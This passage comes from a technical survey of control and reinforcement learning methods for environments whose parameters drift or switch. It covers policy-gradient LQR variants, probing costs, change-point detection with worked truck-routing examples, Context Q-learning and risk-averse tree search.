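Near the optimum, one step multiplies the gain error by some factor ρ below 1. For a Gauss–Newton step with η below 1/2 this factor is 1 − 2η in every system, so η = 0.05 gives ρ = 0.9. If drift then moves the optimal gain by at most v, the error e satisfies

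e(t+1) ≤ ρ·e(t) + v.

The error settles at or below v/(1−ρ), the level at which each step removes as much error as the drift adds. For ρ = 0.9 and v = 0.001, the limit is 0.01. Near *a* = 1.2, by the excess-cost formula, an error of 0.01 adds 0.00036 per step per unit of noise variance, or about 0.02% of the optimal cost. With ρ = 0.99 and the same v, the limit is 0.1 and the excess rises to about 2%. This value of v is close to the drift in the earlier examples, because the optimal gain moves by about 0.0009 when *a* rises by 0.001.

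This calculation assumes that the controller knows the current parameters. If it uses estimates, each step moves the gain towards the optimum for the estimated system. When that optimum is wrong by up to b, the limit becomes b + v/(1−ρ). Under the same drift, the LMS estimator left a typical error of 0.1 in *a*, which shifts the computed gain by about 0.09, nine times the lag from taking only one step per observation. The accuracy of the gain therefore depends mostly on the estimator, and solving the Riccati equation in full would improve it little.

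Gradient steps can fail after a large jump in the parameters. If *a* jumps from 1 to 1.7, only gains between 0.7 and 2.7 stabilise the system, so the old gain of 0.618 no longer works. Its cost is infinite and has no gradient, so the method has no direction to move in. A controller that solves the Riccati equation needs only a good estimate of the new parameters.

### Why probing is necessary and what it costs

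Data from a fixed feedback cannot separate A from B, as in the earlier example with two unknown parameters, because every pair of matrices with the same A − BK fits the data equally well. All these pairs give the same cost for the current gain but can give different gradients.

In that example, where the gain was 0.711, the true system's gradient is 0.52, so the gain should fall, but the estimated system's gradient is zero, so descent stops. The gradient depends on how the system would have responded to a different input, and data collected under a fixed feedback contain no such inputs, so a longer record of the same kind does not help.

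The remedy is to perturb the input randomly, which is called probing. Bhole and colleagues prove that a perturbation with covariance Ψ raises the average cost by exactly tr(S_K Ψ), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single input, this increase is S_K times the perturbation's variance.

With several inputs, the shape of Ψ matters as well as its size. In one of the test systems of Bhole and colleagues, a perturbation in the highest-cost input direction adds 43 times as much cost as an equal one in the lowest-cost direction. Probing both directions with the same variance therefore puts 98% of the added cost in the high-cost direction. If Ψ is proportional to the inverse of S_K, each direction accounts for half. For the same total cost, the low-cost direction then receives 22 times as much variance as before and the high-cost direction about half as much. This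 shape also adds the least cost for a given entropy, a measure of the perturbation's overall randomness.

### RELEARN LQR and a drifting aircraft

Sforni, Carnevale and colleagues (2026) present RELEARN LQR in *Stability-Certified On-Policy Data-Driven LQR via Recursive Learning and Policy Gradient*. At every time step, the method applies the current gain plus a probing signal made of summed sine waves, and records the next state. It then corrects its estimates of A and B with one step of a least-squares estimator that gradually forgets old data, and uses these estimates to take one gradient step on the gain.

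Their theorem concerns a fixed system without noise. If the common step size γ is small enough, and the initial estimates and gain are close enough to their correct values, the errors in both shrink exponentially to zero. The state settles into an oscillation caused by the probing signal, which the designer can make as small as desired. The gain stabilises the true system throughout. Other methods usually require only that the initial gain stabilises the system, but Sforni and colleagues note that they guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

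They tested drift in a simulation of a manoeuvrable aircraft with four state variables and two inputs. Every nonzero entry in the matrices changed by a random amount, moving smoothly to its new value. Four fifths of the change happened over about 22,000 steps, or 18 minutes at 0.05 seconds per step. The errors in the cost and the estimates rose around the middle of the transition, then fell.

The lag recursion shows roughly how large the estimation error is. With γ = 0.0005, the estimator removes on average 0.05% of its error per step, so it lags by at most the amount the matrices drift in 2,000 steps. At their fastest, the matrices made 1/20,000 of their total change per step, so the estimates trailed by up to a tenth of that change, in addition to any delay from averaging past data.

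The drift had practically ended by the time the errors became small again, so the test shows recovery from a slow change rather than performance under endless drift, although Sforni and colleagues describe the outcome as asymptotic tracking. The simulated aircraft had no disturbances, so even weak probing gave accurate estimates. The test included no other adaptive controller. A stability proof for varying parameters or for disturbances remains future work.

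### Data-enabled policy optimisation and policy-gradient adaptive control

Zhao, Dörfler and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Enabled Policy Optimization for Direct Adaptive Learning of the LQR*, compute the gradient without first estimating A and B. Their method, DeePO, stores Λ, the average of the products of past inputs and states with each other, and a second matrix, X̄, with the average products of the next states with those same inputs and states. It represents a gain K by the matrix V that solves

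ΛV = [−K; I],

where the semicolon stacks −K on top of the identity matrix. The product X̄V then equals the closed loop A − BK, apart from an error due to noise. This makes the cost a function of V and the data, and DeePO takes one gradient step on V per observation. It projects each step so that the lower block remains the identity. V always has the same size, whereas earlier methods of this kind used a matrix that grew with the length of the record.

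The method still needs probing even though it bypasses the model, because Λ has no inverse if the input is always the same multiple of the state. The best V gives the same gain as solving a Riccati equation with least-squares estimates. For a fixed system with bounded noise and persistent excitation, Zhao, Dörfler and colleagues bound the average excess cost over T steps. One part of the bound shrinks as 1/√T, and the other is a constant that is smaller when the data are more informative.

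Policy-gradient adaptive control (PGAC) extends this work. The 2025 version by Zhao and colleagues can compute its steps from an estimated model or directly from data, and it can use any of the three kinds of step. It also has a proof of stability, which DeePO lacked. The proof assumes a fixed system, an initial gain that stabilises it, small steps and a high enough signal-to-noise ratio in the data. Under these assumptions, the state stays bounded and the excess cost shrinks exponentially to a level proportional to the inverse of that ratio. Controllers that solve the full problem at each update have comparable guarantees only if they wait between updates and have a safety mechanism in case the state diverges.

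With constant probing and Gaussian noise, the signal-to-noise ratio grows as the square root of time, so the excess cost falls as 1/√t. This improvement relies on old data remaining valid. Both methods weight all past data equally, so under steady drift their estimates lag further and further behind the true parameters. In the scalar example, if *a* has risen steadily from 1 to 1.4, the estimate is about 1.2, and the gain for that value gives a cost 8% above the optimum. Forgetting old data would limit this lag, but the signal-to-noise ratio would then stop growing and the excess cost would no longer fall to zero. The theorems for DeePO and PGAC do not cover that case.

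*Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Tracking via Policy Optimization* (Kang and You, 2026) extends DeePO to a system that has to follow a reference path. The path may change over time, but A and B are again fixed.

### Probing as part of the objective

In PGAC the designer chooses the probing covariance, and the steps on the gain take no account of its cost. Bhole and colleagues derive both the step and the probing from a single objective. Their policy draws the input from a Gaussian distribution with mean −Kx and covariance Ψ. To the usual cost they add a penalty of μ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between this policy and a random reference policy. A policy that never probed would have an infinite penalty. If the reference has the current gain as its mean feedback, one round of improvement gives

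K′ = K − H⁻¹E_K,  Ψ′ = (μ/2)·H⁻¹.

The matrix H thus controls how cautious each step is and how much the policy probes. If the latest policy always serves as the next reference, H keeps growing and the probing dies out. To prevent this, Bhole and colleagues widen the reference distribution before each round, which they call tempering. The update of H becomes βH + S_K, with β below 1. In a fixed, known system, H settles at S_K/(1−β), with S_K evaluated at the optimal gain. Near the optimum, each round then multiplies the gain error by β. Their simulations use β = 0.9, the same value as ρ in the lag example. With m inputs, the probing adds mμ(1−β)/2 to the average cost, or 0.01 for one input with β = 0.9 and μ = 0.2.

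A drifting system needs steps that do not shrink and probing that does not fade. However, the guarantees are for fixed systems. Like those of PGAC, they establish stability and convergence down to a bias if the steps are small and the data informative enough. Bhole and colleagues leave open whether their lower limit on the probing makes the data informative enough. They also estimate the system by least squares over the whole record, so under steady drift their method would fall behind as DeePO and PGAC would.

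They compared their method with PGAC on four chosen systems and 40 random ones, none of which drifted, with 100,000 steps per run and the same probing cost at every step. Probing in proportion to the inverse of H lowered the cost of gain errors on nearly all systems, compared with equal variance in all input directions. The benefit was large on a system where the matrix R gave one input a high cost, but almost absent on one where a similar spread in costs came from B. On a third system, stronger probing of the lower-cost input disturbed a state variable that decays slowly, which raised the cost of gain errors early in the run. When PGAC used the same shape of probing, the two methods differed by at most 0.6% on the chosen systems. The improvement therefore comes from the probing, and PGAC can adopt it without the rest of the method.

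### Stability when the parameters are measured

*Dynamic State-Feedback Control for LPV Systems* (Gießler, Strehle and colleagues, 2025) proves stability under drift for linear parameter-varying (LPV) systems whose parameters the controller can measure. The dependence of A on the parameters is known, B is constant, and time is continuous. The gain moves along the gradient for the current parameters, with a correction that keeps it inside a box of permitted gains.

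The proof relies on finding a single function xᵀXx that decreases for every permitted combination of parameters and gain. Because the closed loop is linear in both, checking the extreme combinations is enough, and the two-state example has eight. If such an X exists, and every gain in the box stabilises the system for every permitted parameter value, the state decays exponentially however fast the parameters vary.

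A version of the argument works for the scalar example. If *a* may take any value between 1 and 1.4 and the gain *k* any value between 0.618 and 0.986, then *a* − *k* always lies between 0.014 and 0.782, so every deviation shrinks even if *a* and *k* both jump at each step. If *a* can reach 1.7, then *a* − *k* can reach 1.7 − 0.618 = 1.082, and the argument fails.

The proof doesn't use the direction of the gradient, so any rule that moved the gain continuously inside the box would be equally stable. The gradient matters only for the cost, and the guarantee on cost covers only constant parameters. If the box contains the optimal gains for all parameter values, the gain converges to the current optimum while the parameter is constant. Gießler and colleagues state that the gain may never reach a moving optimum.

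Their simulation shows why the box is useful. The parameter switched from 2 to 0.5 while the gain was still moving towards the optimum for 2. Without the correction, the gain did not stabilise the new system, and the gradient no longer existed. With the correction, the gain stayed in the box and converged to the new optimum. In a five-second run with rapid changes, the method had a cost of 12.46, against 13.12 for a fixed gain halfway between the optima for the two extreme parameter values. They did not compare it with a controller that looks up the optimal gain for each measured value, which would be a more demanding test.

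### Voltage control under changing loads

Electrical loads change without notice, and a controller may be unable to measure them. In *Data-driven Linear Quadratic Integral Control*, Gießler, Jané-Soneira and Hohmann (2026) simulate a unit that holds the voltage of a small direct-current grid at a set value. They compute the gradient from recent data much as DeePO does, but in continuous time. They prove that the gain converges to the optimum and stabilises the system throughout if the data come from one fixed system and do not change.

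In the simulation, the load jumped twice and the set voltage once. The controller used only the latest 0.1 seconds of data and added a random signal with a standard deviation of 1 volt to an operating voltage of about 400 volts. After each jump in the load, the data window contained observations from two systems. The controller detected this because no single linear system could fit the data, and it held the gain constant for 0.1 seconds until the old data had left the window. The gains on voltage and current then came within 0.01 of their new optimum in 25 milliseconds.

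The recognition test checks the rank of a data matrix. It works only without measurement noise, because no linear system fits noisy data exactly. The task was also fairly easy to handle with a fixed gain, since the optimal gains on voltage and current changed by less than 0.12 between loads.

The controller also feeds back the accumulated voltage error, which supplies the nonzero input needed to hold the voltage steady. If the gain changes, the same accumulated error produces a different input, which disturbs the voltage. Gießler and colleagues avoid this by applying the gain to changes in the measurements and adding the result to the previous input. Changing the gain then has no effect while the system is at rest.

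## Detecting that the environment has switched and changing policy

The voltage controller computed new gains after every jump in the load. If the same few loads keep returning, it could store the gains for each one and reuse them once it identifies the load. It must then infer the current load from the transitions it observes, and decide how much evidence to collect before it changes policy.

### Hidden modes

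Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, define a hidden-mode Markov decision process as a set of Markov decision processes, called modes, with the same states and actions. The controller sees the state but not the mode, which changes according to a Markov chain that the controller's actions do not affect. Their example is a lift system with a morning rush hour mode, an evening rush hour mode and a quiet mode.

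The hidden-mode process is a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the controller sees only part of the state. Treating it as a general POMDP is wasteful because, with M modes, N states and K actions, the general model has M²N²K transition probabilities, while the hidden-mode model has N²MK + M². Choi and colleagues simulate a road with one lane blocked, using 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, which gives 1,152 probabilities for the general model and 393 for the hidden-mode model. Their learning algorithm could fit models with several hundred states and a few modes, for which the general POMDP algorithm did not finish in a reasonable time.

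Even with a known model, finding the best policy is hard. Suppose a dispatcher sends each truck over a bridge or through a tunnel, and each late truck incurs a penalty of 1. Over the bridge, 10% of trucks are late in normal times and 50% during roadworks. Through the tunnel, 30% are late with or without roadworks. If the dispatcher puts the probability of roadworks at 5% and a truck on the bridge is then late, Bayes' rule raises this probability to 21%. For the next truck alone, the tunnel is better once the probability exceeds 50%.

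But the choice of route also affects what the dispatcher learns, because only trucks on the bridge provide evidence about the mode. An exact plan must account for every belief that future observations might produce. With two routes and two outcomes, there are more than a million possible records after ten trucks. Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, note that the exact problem is PSPACE-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2001), in *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems*, developed a solver that uses the structure of the modes. It needed several orders of magnitude less time and memory than a general POMDP solver, but it still cannot solve large problems.

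A Markov chain also models the length of a mode poorly. It gives the mode the same chance of ending at every step, even when the mode is a two-hour rush hour and a lift controller makes a decision every second. Hadoux and colleagues let each mode have any distribution of durations. A hidden-mode process would need a separate copy of the mode for each remaining duration to do this, or 7,200 copies for this rush hour. Hadoux and colleagues plan approximately, by simulating possible futures from the current belief about the mode and its remaining duration.

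If the modes follow a regular schedule, the controller may not need to infer them. Choi, Zhang and Yeung (2004), in *Reinforcement learning in episodic non-stationary markovian environments*, add information to the state so that ordinary learning methods work. For daily traffic, that information could be the time of day.

### Comparing stored models

Detection methods avoid planning over beliefs. They follow the policy for one mode until the data favour another. da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, introduced RLCD, which does not need to know the number of modes in advance. Padakandla describes its steps:

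1. For each mode found so far, the learner stores estimates of the transition probabilities and rewards.
2. After each transition, it updates an error score for every stored model, based on how badly that model predicts the observations.
3. The model with the lowest score becomes the active one.
4. If every score exceeds a threshold, the learner creates a new model.

The threshold is hard to set because the error score is a heuristic that can't be read directly as a probability or false-alarm rate. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) reports that RLCD created more than four models when run on a random process with a single change.

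Hadoux, Beynier and Weng (2014), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Non-stationary Environments via Sequential Change-point Detection*, replaced the error score with a cumulative likelihood-ratio test. For each stored mode i, the learner keeps a total S_i and updates it after a transition from x to y under action u:

S_i ← max(0, S_i + ln[p_i(y | x, u)/p₀(y | x, u)]).

Here p_i is the estimated model of mode i, and p₀ gives every next state the same probability. With ten states, a model that gave the observed transition a probability of 0.4 gains ln 4 = 1.39, and one that gave it 0.02 loses 1.61. The test declares a change when the largest total exceeds a threshold. (The formula in Padakandla's survey also contains a ratio of rewards, but the survey sets its denominator to zero.)

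Taking the maximum with zero makes the test fast because it stops a mode's total from going negative. Without it, a mode that lost 1.61 at each of 1,000 steps would have a total of −1,610 when it became active, and would need more than 1,000 good predictions to recover. Hadoux and colleagues report that their method has fewer parameters than RLCD, is easier to tune, and performed better on several application problems.

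### False alarms, delay and lost reward

When the designer knows both the old mode and the new one, the detector can compare them directly. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, use the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic in their experiments without prior knowledge of when the change will occur. It starts at zero and follows

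S ← (1 + S)·p₁(y | x, u)/p₀(y | x, u),

where p₀ is now the old mode and p₁ the new one. The controller switches policy when S exceeds a threshold h.

With threshold h, a false alarm takes at least h steps on average. While the old mode is active, the ratio p₁/p₀ averages 1, because weighting it by p₀ gives p₁, which sums to 1. S therefore rises by one per step on average, and the alarm goes off only when S is above h.

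A late truck on the bridge multiplies 1 + S by 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a punctual one multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. During roadworks the logarithm of this factor averages 0.51, which is the information number I. When false alarms are rare, the delay before a correct alarm is roughly (ln h)/I. Each truck sent over the bridge during the delay costs 0.2 more than one sent through the tunnel.

Suppose roadworks begin once per 1,000 trucks, and that after a false alarm the dispatcher uses the tunnel for 50 trucks before discovering the error, which adds a loss of 10. The approximate losses per 1,000 trucks are as follows.

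| threshold h | delay in trucks | loss from delay | loss from false alarms, at most | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0 | 1.8 | 100 | 101.8 |
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 2.7 | 10 | 12.7 |
| 10,000 | 18.0 | 3.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 100,000 | 22.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 5.4 |

A tenfold increase in the threshold adds only 4.5 trucks to the delay, so if the modes last long enough, setting the threshold too high does much less harm than setting it too low. But if roadworks usually ended after ten trucks, a detector with a threshold of 10,000 would miss most of them.

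A learner that tracked the fraction of late trucks on the bridge with a step size of 0.05 would switch after about 14 trucks, so detection brings no benefit in a problem this small. With hundreds of states, detection can be much faster than relearning. Every transition that differs between the modes helps identify the mode, whereas a tabular learner has to correct the values of each state separately.

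Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, minimises the loss relative to a controller that can see the mode. After a series of approximations, the best rule is still a threshold, but its level depends on the current state.

### When the current policy hides the change

Once the dispatcher uses the tunnel, the detector has to detect the end of the roadworks, but 30% of the trucks in the tunnel are late in either mode. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, the information number is zero, and S rises by exactly one per truck. With a threshold of 1,000, the alarm goes off after about 1,000 trucks whether or not the roadworks have ended.

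Padakandla objects that the method of Banerjee and colleagues fails if both modes predict the same transitions under the current policy, because the statistic then crosses any threshold set in advance. The survey calls the statistic CUSUM, but the formula it gives is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion. CUSUM adds up logarithms of the likelihood ratio and, like the test of Hadoux and colleagues, does not let the total fall below zero. When the modes predict the same transitions, as in the tunnel, the data provide no evidence of which mode is active. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is zero, so CUSUM would stay where it was and never raise an alarm.

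The alarm carries no information about the mode. In any unchanged mode, the statistic rises by one per step on average, so it triggers a false alarm about every h steps, which is not unusually often.

If the designer knows how often changes happen, a timer can be sensible. The Shiryaev statistic, which Banerjee and colleagues use in that case, divides each update by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the probability of a change at each step. Without informative data, the statistic still rises, because it becomes more likely over time that the change has already happened. With ρ = 0.01, that probability reaches 95% after about 298 steps.

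Their two-threshold strategy uses the rise to trigger a test:

- While S is at or below the lower threshold, the controller follows the optimal policy for the old mode.
- While S is between the thresholds, it chooses in each state the action that best separates the two modes.
- Once S exceeds the upper threshold, it switches to the optimal policy for the new mode.

The action that best separates the two modes is the one with the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions of the next state. For the dispatcher this is the bridge, because the divergence for the tunnel is zero.

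With thresholds of 50 and 1,000, S reaches 51 after 51 trucks in the tunnel, and the dispatcher sends the next one over the bridge. If it is late, S falls to 52 × 0.2 = 10.4, and the dispatcher returns to the tunnel for another 40 trucks. If it is on time, S rises to 52 × 1.8 = 93.6 and the test continues. Five punctual trucks in a row bring S above 1,000. This has a 59% chance of happening if the roadworks have ended, and a 3% chance if they have not.

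The reply works only if the ratio uses the action the controller actually takes, as in the formula of Banerjee and colleagues. Padakandla's version keeps the old mode's policy in the ratio throughout, which would discard the evidence from the test. The method also fails if the modes have the same transition probabilities under every action, for instance when only the costs have changed. The ratio must then include the observed costs. The test policy also ignores costs, so it may choose an informative action with a very high cost.

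Padakandla and colleagues use a simpler remedy, in which the learner takes a random action with a small probability ε at every step. Sending 10% of the trucks over the bridge during roadworks would add 0.02 to the average cost per truck. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) describes the same difficulty with rarely tried actions in bandits, which are decision problems with a single state.

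Banerjee and colleagues tested their strategy on a simulated warehouse. Demand followed a Poisson distribution with mean 2, then changed to a uniform distribution at a random time, on average after about 100 steps. The controller set the size of each order and paid for orders, storage and unmet demand. The table shows average discounted costs over 1,000 runs. The ideal controller is told when the change occurs, and the POMDP column gives the costs of an approximate solution that plans over beliefs.

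| maximum stock | cost of one unit of unmet demand | ideal | one threshold | two thresholds | POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 4,057 | 4,980 | 4,579 | 4,688 |
| 20 | 200 | 4,229 | 5,678 | 5,051 | 5,144 |
| 20 | 300 | 4,277 | 5,884 | 5,238 | 5,325 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,336 | 2,619 | 2,515 | 2,677 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,445 | 2,902 | 2,728 | 2,876 |
| 10 | 300 | 2,550 | 2,920 | 2,813 | 3,020 |

The second threshold removed between 29% and 43% of the excess over the ideal cost. The benefit was larger with a maximum stock of 20, where the most informative policy had an information number of 8.45, compared with 2.56 to 3.24 for the ordinary policy. With a maximum stock of 10, the ordinary policy was already nearly as informative as possible. Banerjee and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the lowest cost in each setting, which an operator could do only with an accurate simulator. The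 controller also knew both modes exactly.

### Context Q-learning

Context Q-learning, the method of Padakandla and colleagues, does not need a model of the modes. It keeps a separate table of action values for each mode and repeats these steps:

1. It chooses an action from the active table, with some random exploration, and updates that table by ordinary Q-learning.
2. It adds the state, the reward and the next state to a record.
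3. It searches the record for a point where the distribution of these triples changed. The test fits Dirichlet distributions, which describe random proportions, and uses random reshufflings of the record to judge whether a change is significant.
4. If it finds a change, it moves to the table for the next mode.

The learner must know the order in which the modes occur, although not when they change. This strong assumption makes false alarms harmful. If two modes alternate, one false alarm makes the learner update each table with data from the wrong mode until another detection error corrects the mismatch. The test also assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, but Q-learning changes its policy as it learns, which changes how often the system visits each state.

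Keeping a separate table for each mode prevents catastrophic forgetting, in which the learner overwrites what it knew about one mode while learning another. The memory required depends on the number of modes, not on how often the environment switches between them. In the traffic problem below, with 324 states and 11 actions, each mode's table has 3,564 values. A full table of transition probabilities, of the kind RLCD estimates, would have more than a million entries per mode.

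Padakandla and colleagues first tested detection on random processes that changed at step 1,000 of 2,000. On average, the test placed the change at step 987 when the learner explored at random with a fixed probability, and at step 1,001 under another exploration rule. Because the first average falls before the true change, these figures measure how accurately the test locates a change in a record, not how soon it would raise an alarm.

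They also measured precision, the fraction of alarms that were correct, and recall, the fraction of changes detected, counting an alarm as correct if it came within 100 steps of the change. Context Q-learning had a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.75 with five states and five actions. The two-threshold strategy's results depended heavily on its settings. With an upper threshold of 100, precision was 0.05 and recall was 1. With 1,000 they were 0.71 and 0.8, and with 100,000 they were 1 and 0.2. The low precision at 100 is expected because that setting permits a false alarm about every 100 steps and the change came only at step 1,000. With the threshold of 1,000 on processes with eight states and eight actions, the strategy detected no changes correctly, while Context Q-learning detected them all.

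The next table shows average total rewards on random processes that either changed once in 2,000 steps or alternated between two modes every 1,000 steps for 4,000 steps. UCRL2, a method for limiting regret, restarts its estimates on a schedule.

| method | one change | three changes |
|---|---|---|
| known optimal policies with change detection | 539 | – |
| Context Q-learning | 366 | 946 |
| Q-learning | 287 | 867 |
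| UCRL2 | 177 | 440 |
| Repeated Update Q-learning | 103 | 253 |
| RLCD | 91 | – |

Context Q-learning earned 27% more reward than Q-learning when the environment changed once, but only 9% more when it changed three times, even though only the second test let it return to a stored table. The difference in reward in the second test, 79, is smaller than the standard deviation of either method. In the first test, Context Q-learning benefited from starting the new mode with an empty table instead of misleading old values. But in Csáji and Monostori's scheduling experiments, starting from old values worked better than starting from none. Which start is better probably depends on how similar the modes are.

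A simulation of a sensor that harvests energy and transmits data gives clearer evidence for storing policies. The rate of energy supply changed once during learning, and the evaluation then covered both modes. Context Q-learning had an average cost of 499, compared with 676 for Q-learning, whose single table suited only the latest mode.

Oliveira, Bazzan and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement learning-based control of traffic lights in non-stationary environments*, described an early application of context detection to traffic signals, using a microscopic traffic simulator. Padakandla and colleagues simulated a junction with four incoming lanes, each 150 metres long. The controller observed whether each queue was short, medium or long, and chose a green phase of 20 to 70 seconds. The number of vehicles changed halfway through a million simulated seconds. The mean long-run discounted cost,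 based on the total length of the queues, was 1,100 with Context Q-learning and 1,400 with Q-learning, a reduction of 21%. These figures are only rough because the reported statistics are inconsistent. The medians are 1,000 and 1,300, each 100 below the mean, but the standard deviations are only 34 and 67, and a median cannot differ from the mean by more than one standard deviation.

*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents MBCD, which detects changes of context and stores the dynamics models and policies it has learned for different contexts.

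### Drift that raises no alarm

A detector that compares two stored modes may not respond to parameters between them. Suppose the scalar system has stored gains for *a* = 1 and *a* = 1.4, with Gaussian noise. The likelihood ratio favours the second mode only when *a* is above 1.2. If *a* drifts from 1 to 1.19 and stays there, the ratio still favours the first mode, and the controller keeps a gain whose cost is 6.2% above the optimum. Switching would not help, because the other stored gain's cost is 6.4% above the optimum. Reducing the loss would require another stored mode or a new gain.

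Drift beyond the last stored mode is more dangerous. After the controller has switched to the gain for 1.4, a further rise in *a* only strengthens the evidence for that mode over the other. At *a* = 1.8 the cost is 66% above the optimum, and at 1.986 the system becomes unstable. With a drift of 0.001 per step, the system goes from *a* = 1.4 to instability in 586 steps, and the detector never raises another alarm.

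RLCD can also miss slow drift because it keeps updating the active model, so the estimates may follow the parameters closely enough to keep the error score low. The model then gradually stops describing the original mode, and the learner has no copy of the original model if that mode returns.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest a generalised likelihood-ratio test for cases where the new mode is unknown. It considers every parameter value at least a chosen distance from the current reference, and every possible change time within a recent window. After an alarm, the best-fitting value becomes the new reference. In the scalar example, switching to a new gain each time *a* had risen by 0.1 would keep the excess cost to about 1.5%, not counting the loss during the detection delay. The controller then re-estimates the system at intervals instead of recalling stored policies. Banerjee and colleagues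 did not test this version.

Methods that restart learning when they detect a change have had mixed results recently. In *Detection Is All You Need* (2025), a bandit method designed for sudden changes outperformed existing methods designed for drift, even in simulations of drifting environments. But *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) proves that the detector in MASTER, a leading general-purpose method, does not trigger within runs of practical length. As a result, MASTER performs much like an algorithm that restarts at random times.

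## Planning with a known bound or forecast of the change

Planning methods use advance knowledge about changes in the environment's parameters, either a full forecast or only a limit on how fast they can change. For example, a dispatcher who knows when roadworks will begin can change routes that day without waiting for an alarm from a detector, which can come only after the environment has changed.

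### How far ahead to plan

The time-varying optimum depends on the parameters at every future time, but discounting makes the distant ones unimportant. If each step costs between 0 and G, everything beyond the first N steps adds at most

α^N·G/(1−α).

For α = 0.9, G = 1 and N = 50, this is about 0.05, or 0.5% of the largest possible cost of 10. At α = 0.99, reaching the same percentage takes about 525 steps.

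If a planner has a correct forecast for the next N steps and uses model predictive control, replanning after every action, its total loss relative to the time-varying optimum is at most α^N·G/(1−α). Each new plan adds one step at the far end, which contributes at most α^N·G when discounted to the time of the previous plan, and the discounted sum of these contributions gives the bound.

Forecasts are rarely correct that far ahead. If the planner assumes constant costs while they drift by up to 0.001 per step, its error i steps ahead is at most 0.001·i, weighted by α^i. At α = 0.9, these weighted errors add up to at most 0.09, which is more than the loss from stopping at 50 steps. A better forecast helps most nine or ten steps ahead, where the weighted error is largest.

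The planner needs only the first action of each plan, and a fairly short forecast is often enough to determine it. N is a solution horizon if every optimal plan of at least N steps starts with an action that is also optimal for the infinite-horizon problem. With finitely many actions, each state has such an N at any given time, because the effect of the distant future eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the optimal actions and the rest. An action is certain to be optimal once its N-step cost is lower than that of every alternative by more than α^N·G/(1−α). For α = 0.9 and G = 1, a gap of 0.5 takes 29 steps to confirm and a gap of 0.05 takes 51. If two actions are exactly tied, a finite forecast may be unable to separate them, but the choice then hardly matters.

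In the scalar regulator, a known jump in *a* barely affects the best gain until the last few steps before the jump, so a forecast of two or three steps is enough.

### Planning for the worst permitted change

Often the planner knows only how fast the environment can change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson designed risk-averse tree search (RATS) for this case. It treats the environment as an opponent that makes the worst change the limits allow. Their version maximises rewards, which lie between −1 and 1. At every step, RATS does the following:

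1. It takes a snapshot of the current transition probabilities and rewards, which it assumes to be correct.
2. It builds a tree of possible futures to a fixed depth, alternating between its own actions and the environment's responses.
3. For a step i steps ahead, it lowers the expected reward by (L_r + L_p)·i and shifts the transition probabilities towards bad states by a distance of up to L_p·i.
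4. It works backwards through the tree, choosing the best action at each of its own turns, and carries out the first one.

The reduction in reward is the same for every action at a given depth, so it affects the choice only when some paths end sooner than others. Suppose the driver choosing between the motorway and the local road knows only that either road's cost can rise by 0.1 per stage. The worst cases are then 14.5 for the motorway and 16.5 for the local road, so the driver wrongly takes the motorway. If the driver knows that the local road's cost can rise by only 0.02 per stage, its worst case is 12.9 and the driver correctly takes the local road. Worst-case planning therefore benefits from separate limits for each action.

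RATS simplifies the opponent's problem by comparing each future model only with the snapshot, not with the model one step earlier. The opponent can then swing the environment from one extreme to another between steps, which makes the plan too cautious.

Second, RATS computes the worst transition probabilities with a formula that moves probability only to the next state with the lowest value. This does not always give the worst case, although Lecarpentier and Rachelson present it as the exact solution. Suppose an action leads with certainty to a state worth 1. A state worth 0 is at distance 1, a state worth −1 is at distance 10, and the limit is 1. The formula moves a tenth of the probability to the distant state, which gives an expected value of 0.8. Moving all of it to the nearby state is also permitted and gives 0. The value that RATS computes is therefore not a guaranteed minimum.

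They tested RATS on a small grid with a goal on each side of the start and holes to avoid. The reward was 1 for reaching a goal and -1 for falling into a hole, with a discount factor of 0.9. At first every move worked as intended, but the probability that a move left or right would slip up or down then rose to 0.45. A parameter controlled which side became slippery, from only the left at 0 to only the right at 1.

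The goal on the right was closer. A planner that treated each snapshot as permanent always started towards it, while RATS always started left because the way to the right would be risky if moves began to slip. The snapshot planner did well when only the left side became slippery and badly when only the right side did. RATS's results varied less. It also had the best average return in the worst 5% of runs, ahead of even a planner given the true future, because that planner maximised the average over all runs. The grid was chosen to illustrate the method, so the test shows how caution can help but not how often it helps.

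### The cost of searching the tree

In the grid, a tree of depth 6 reached the end of every path. Larger problems need deeper trees, and with S states and A actions, a tree of depth d can have (S·A)^d end points. For 100 states, 4 actions and depth 6, this is about 4 × 10^15, though the number is smaller if each state can lead to only a few others. Even the small experiment, with 96 episodes of at most ten steps, required computing up to 90 million transitions. Lecarpentier and Rachelson leave scaling up to future work.

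When there are few states, a program could avoid much of this work by computing each state's worst-case value once per depth and storing it. This works because RATS compares future models only with the snapshot, so a state has the same worst-case value wherever it appears at a given depth. With 100 states and 4 actions, planning 50 steps ahead would then take 20,000 worst-case calculations per decision.

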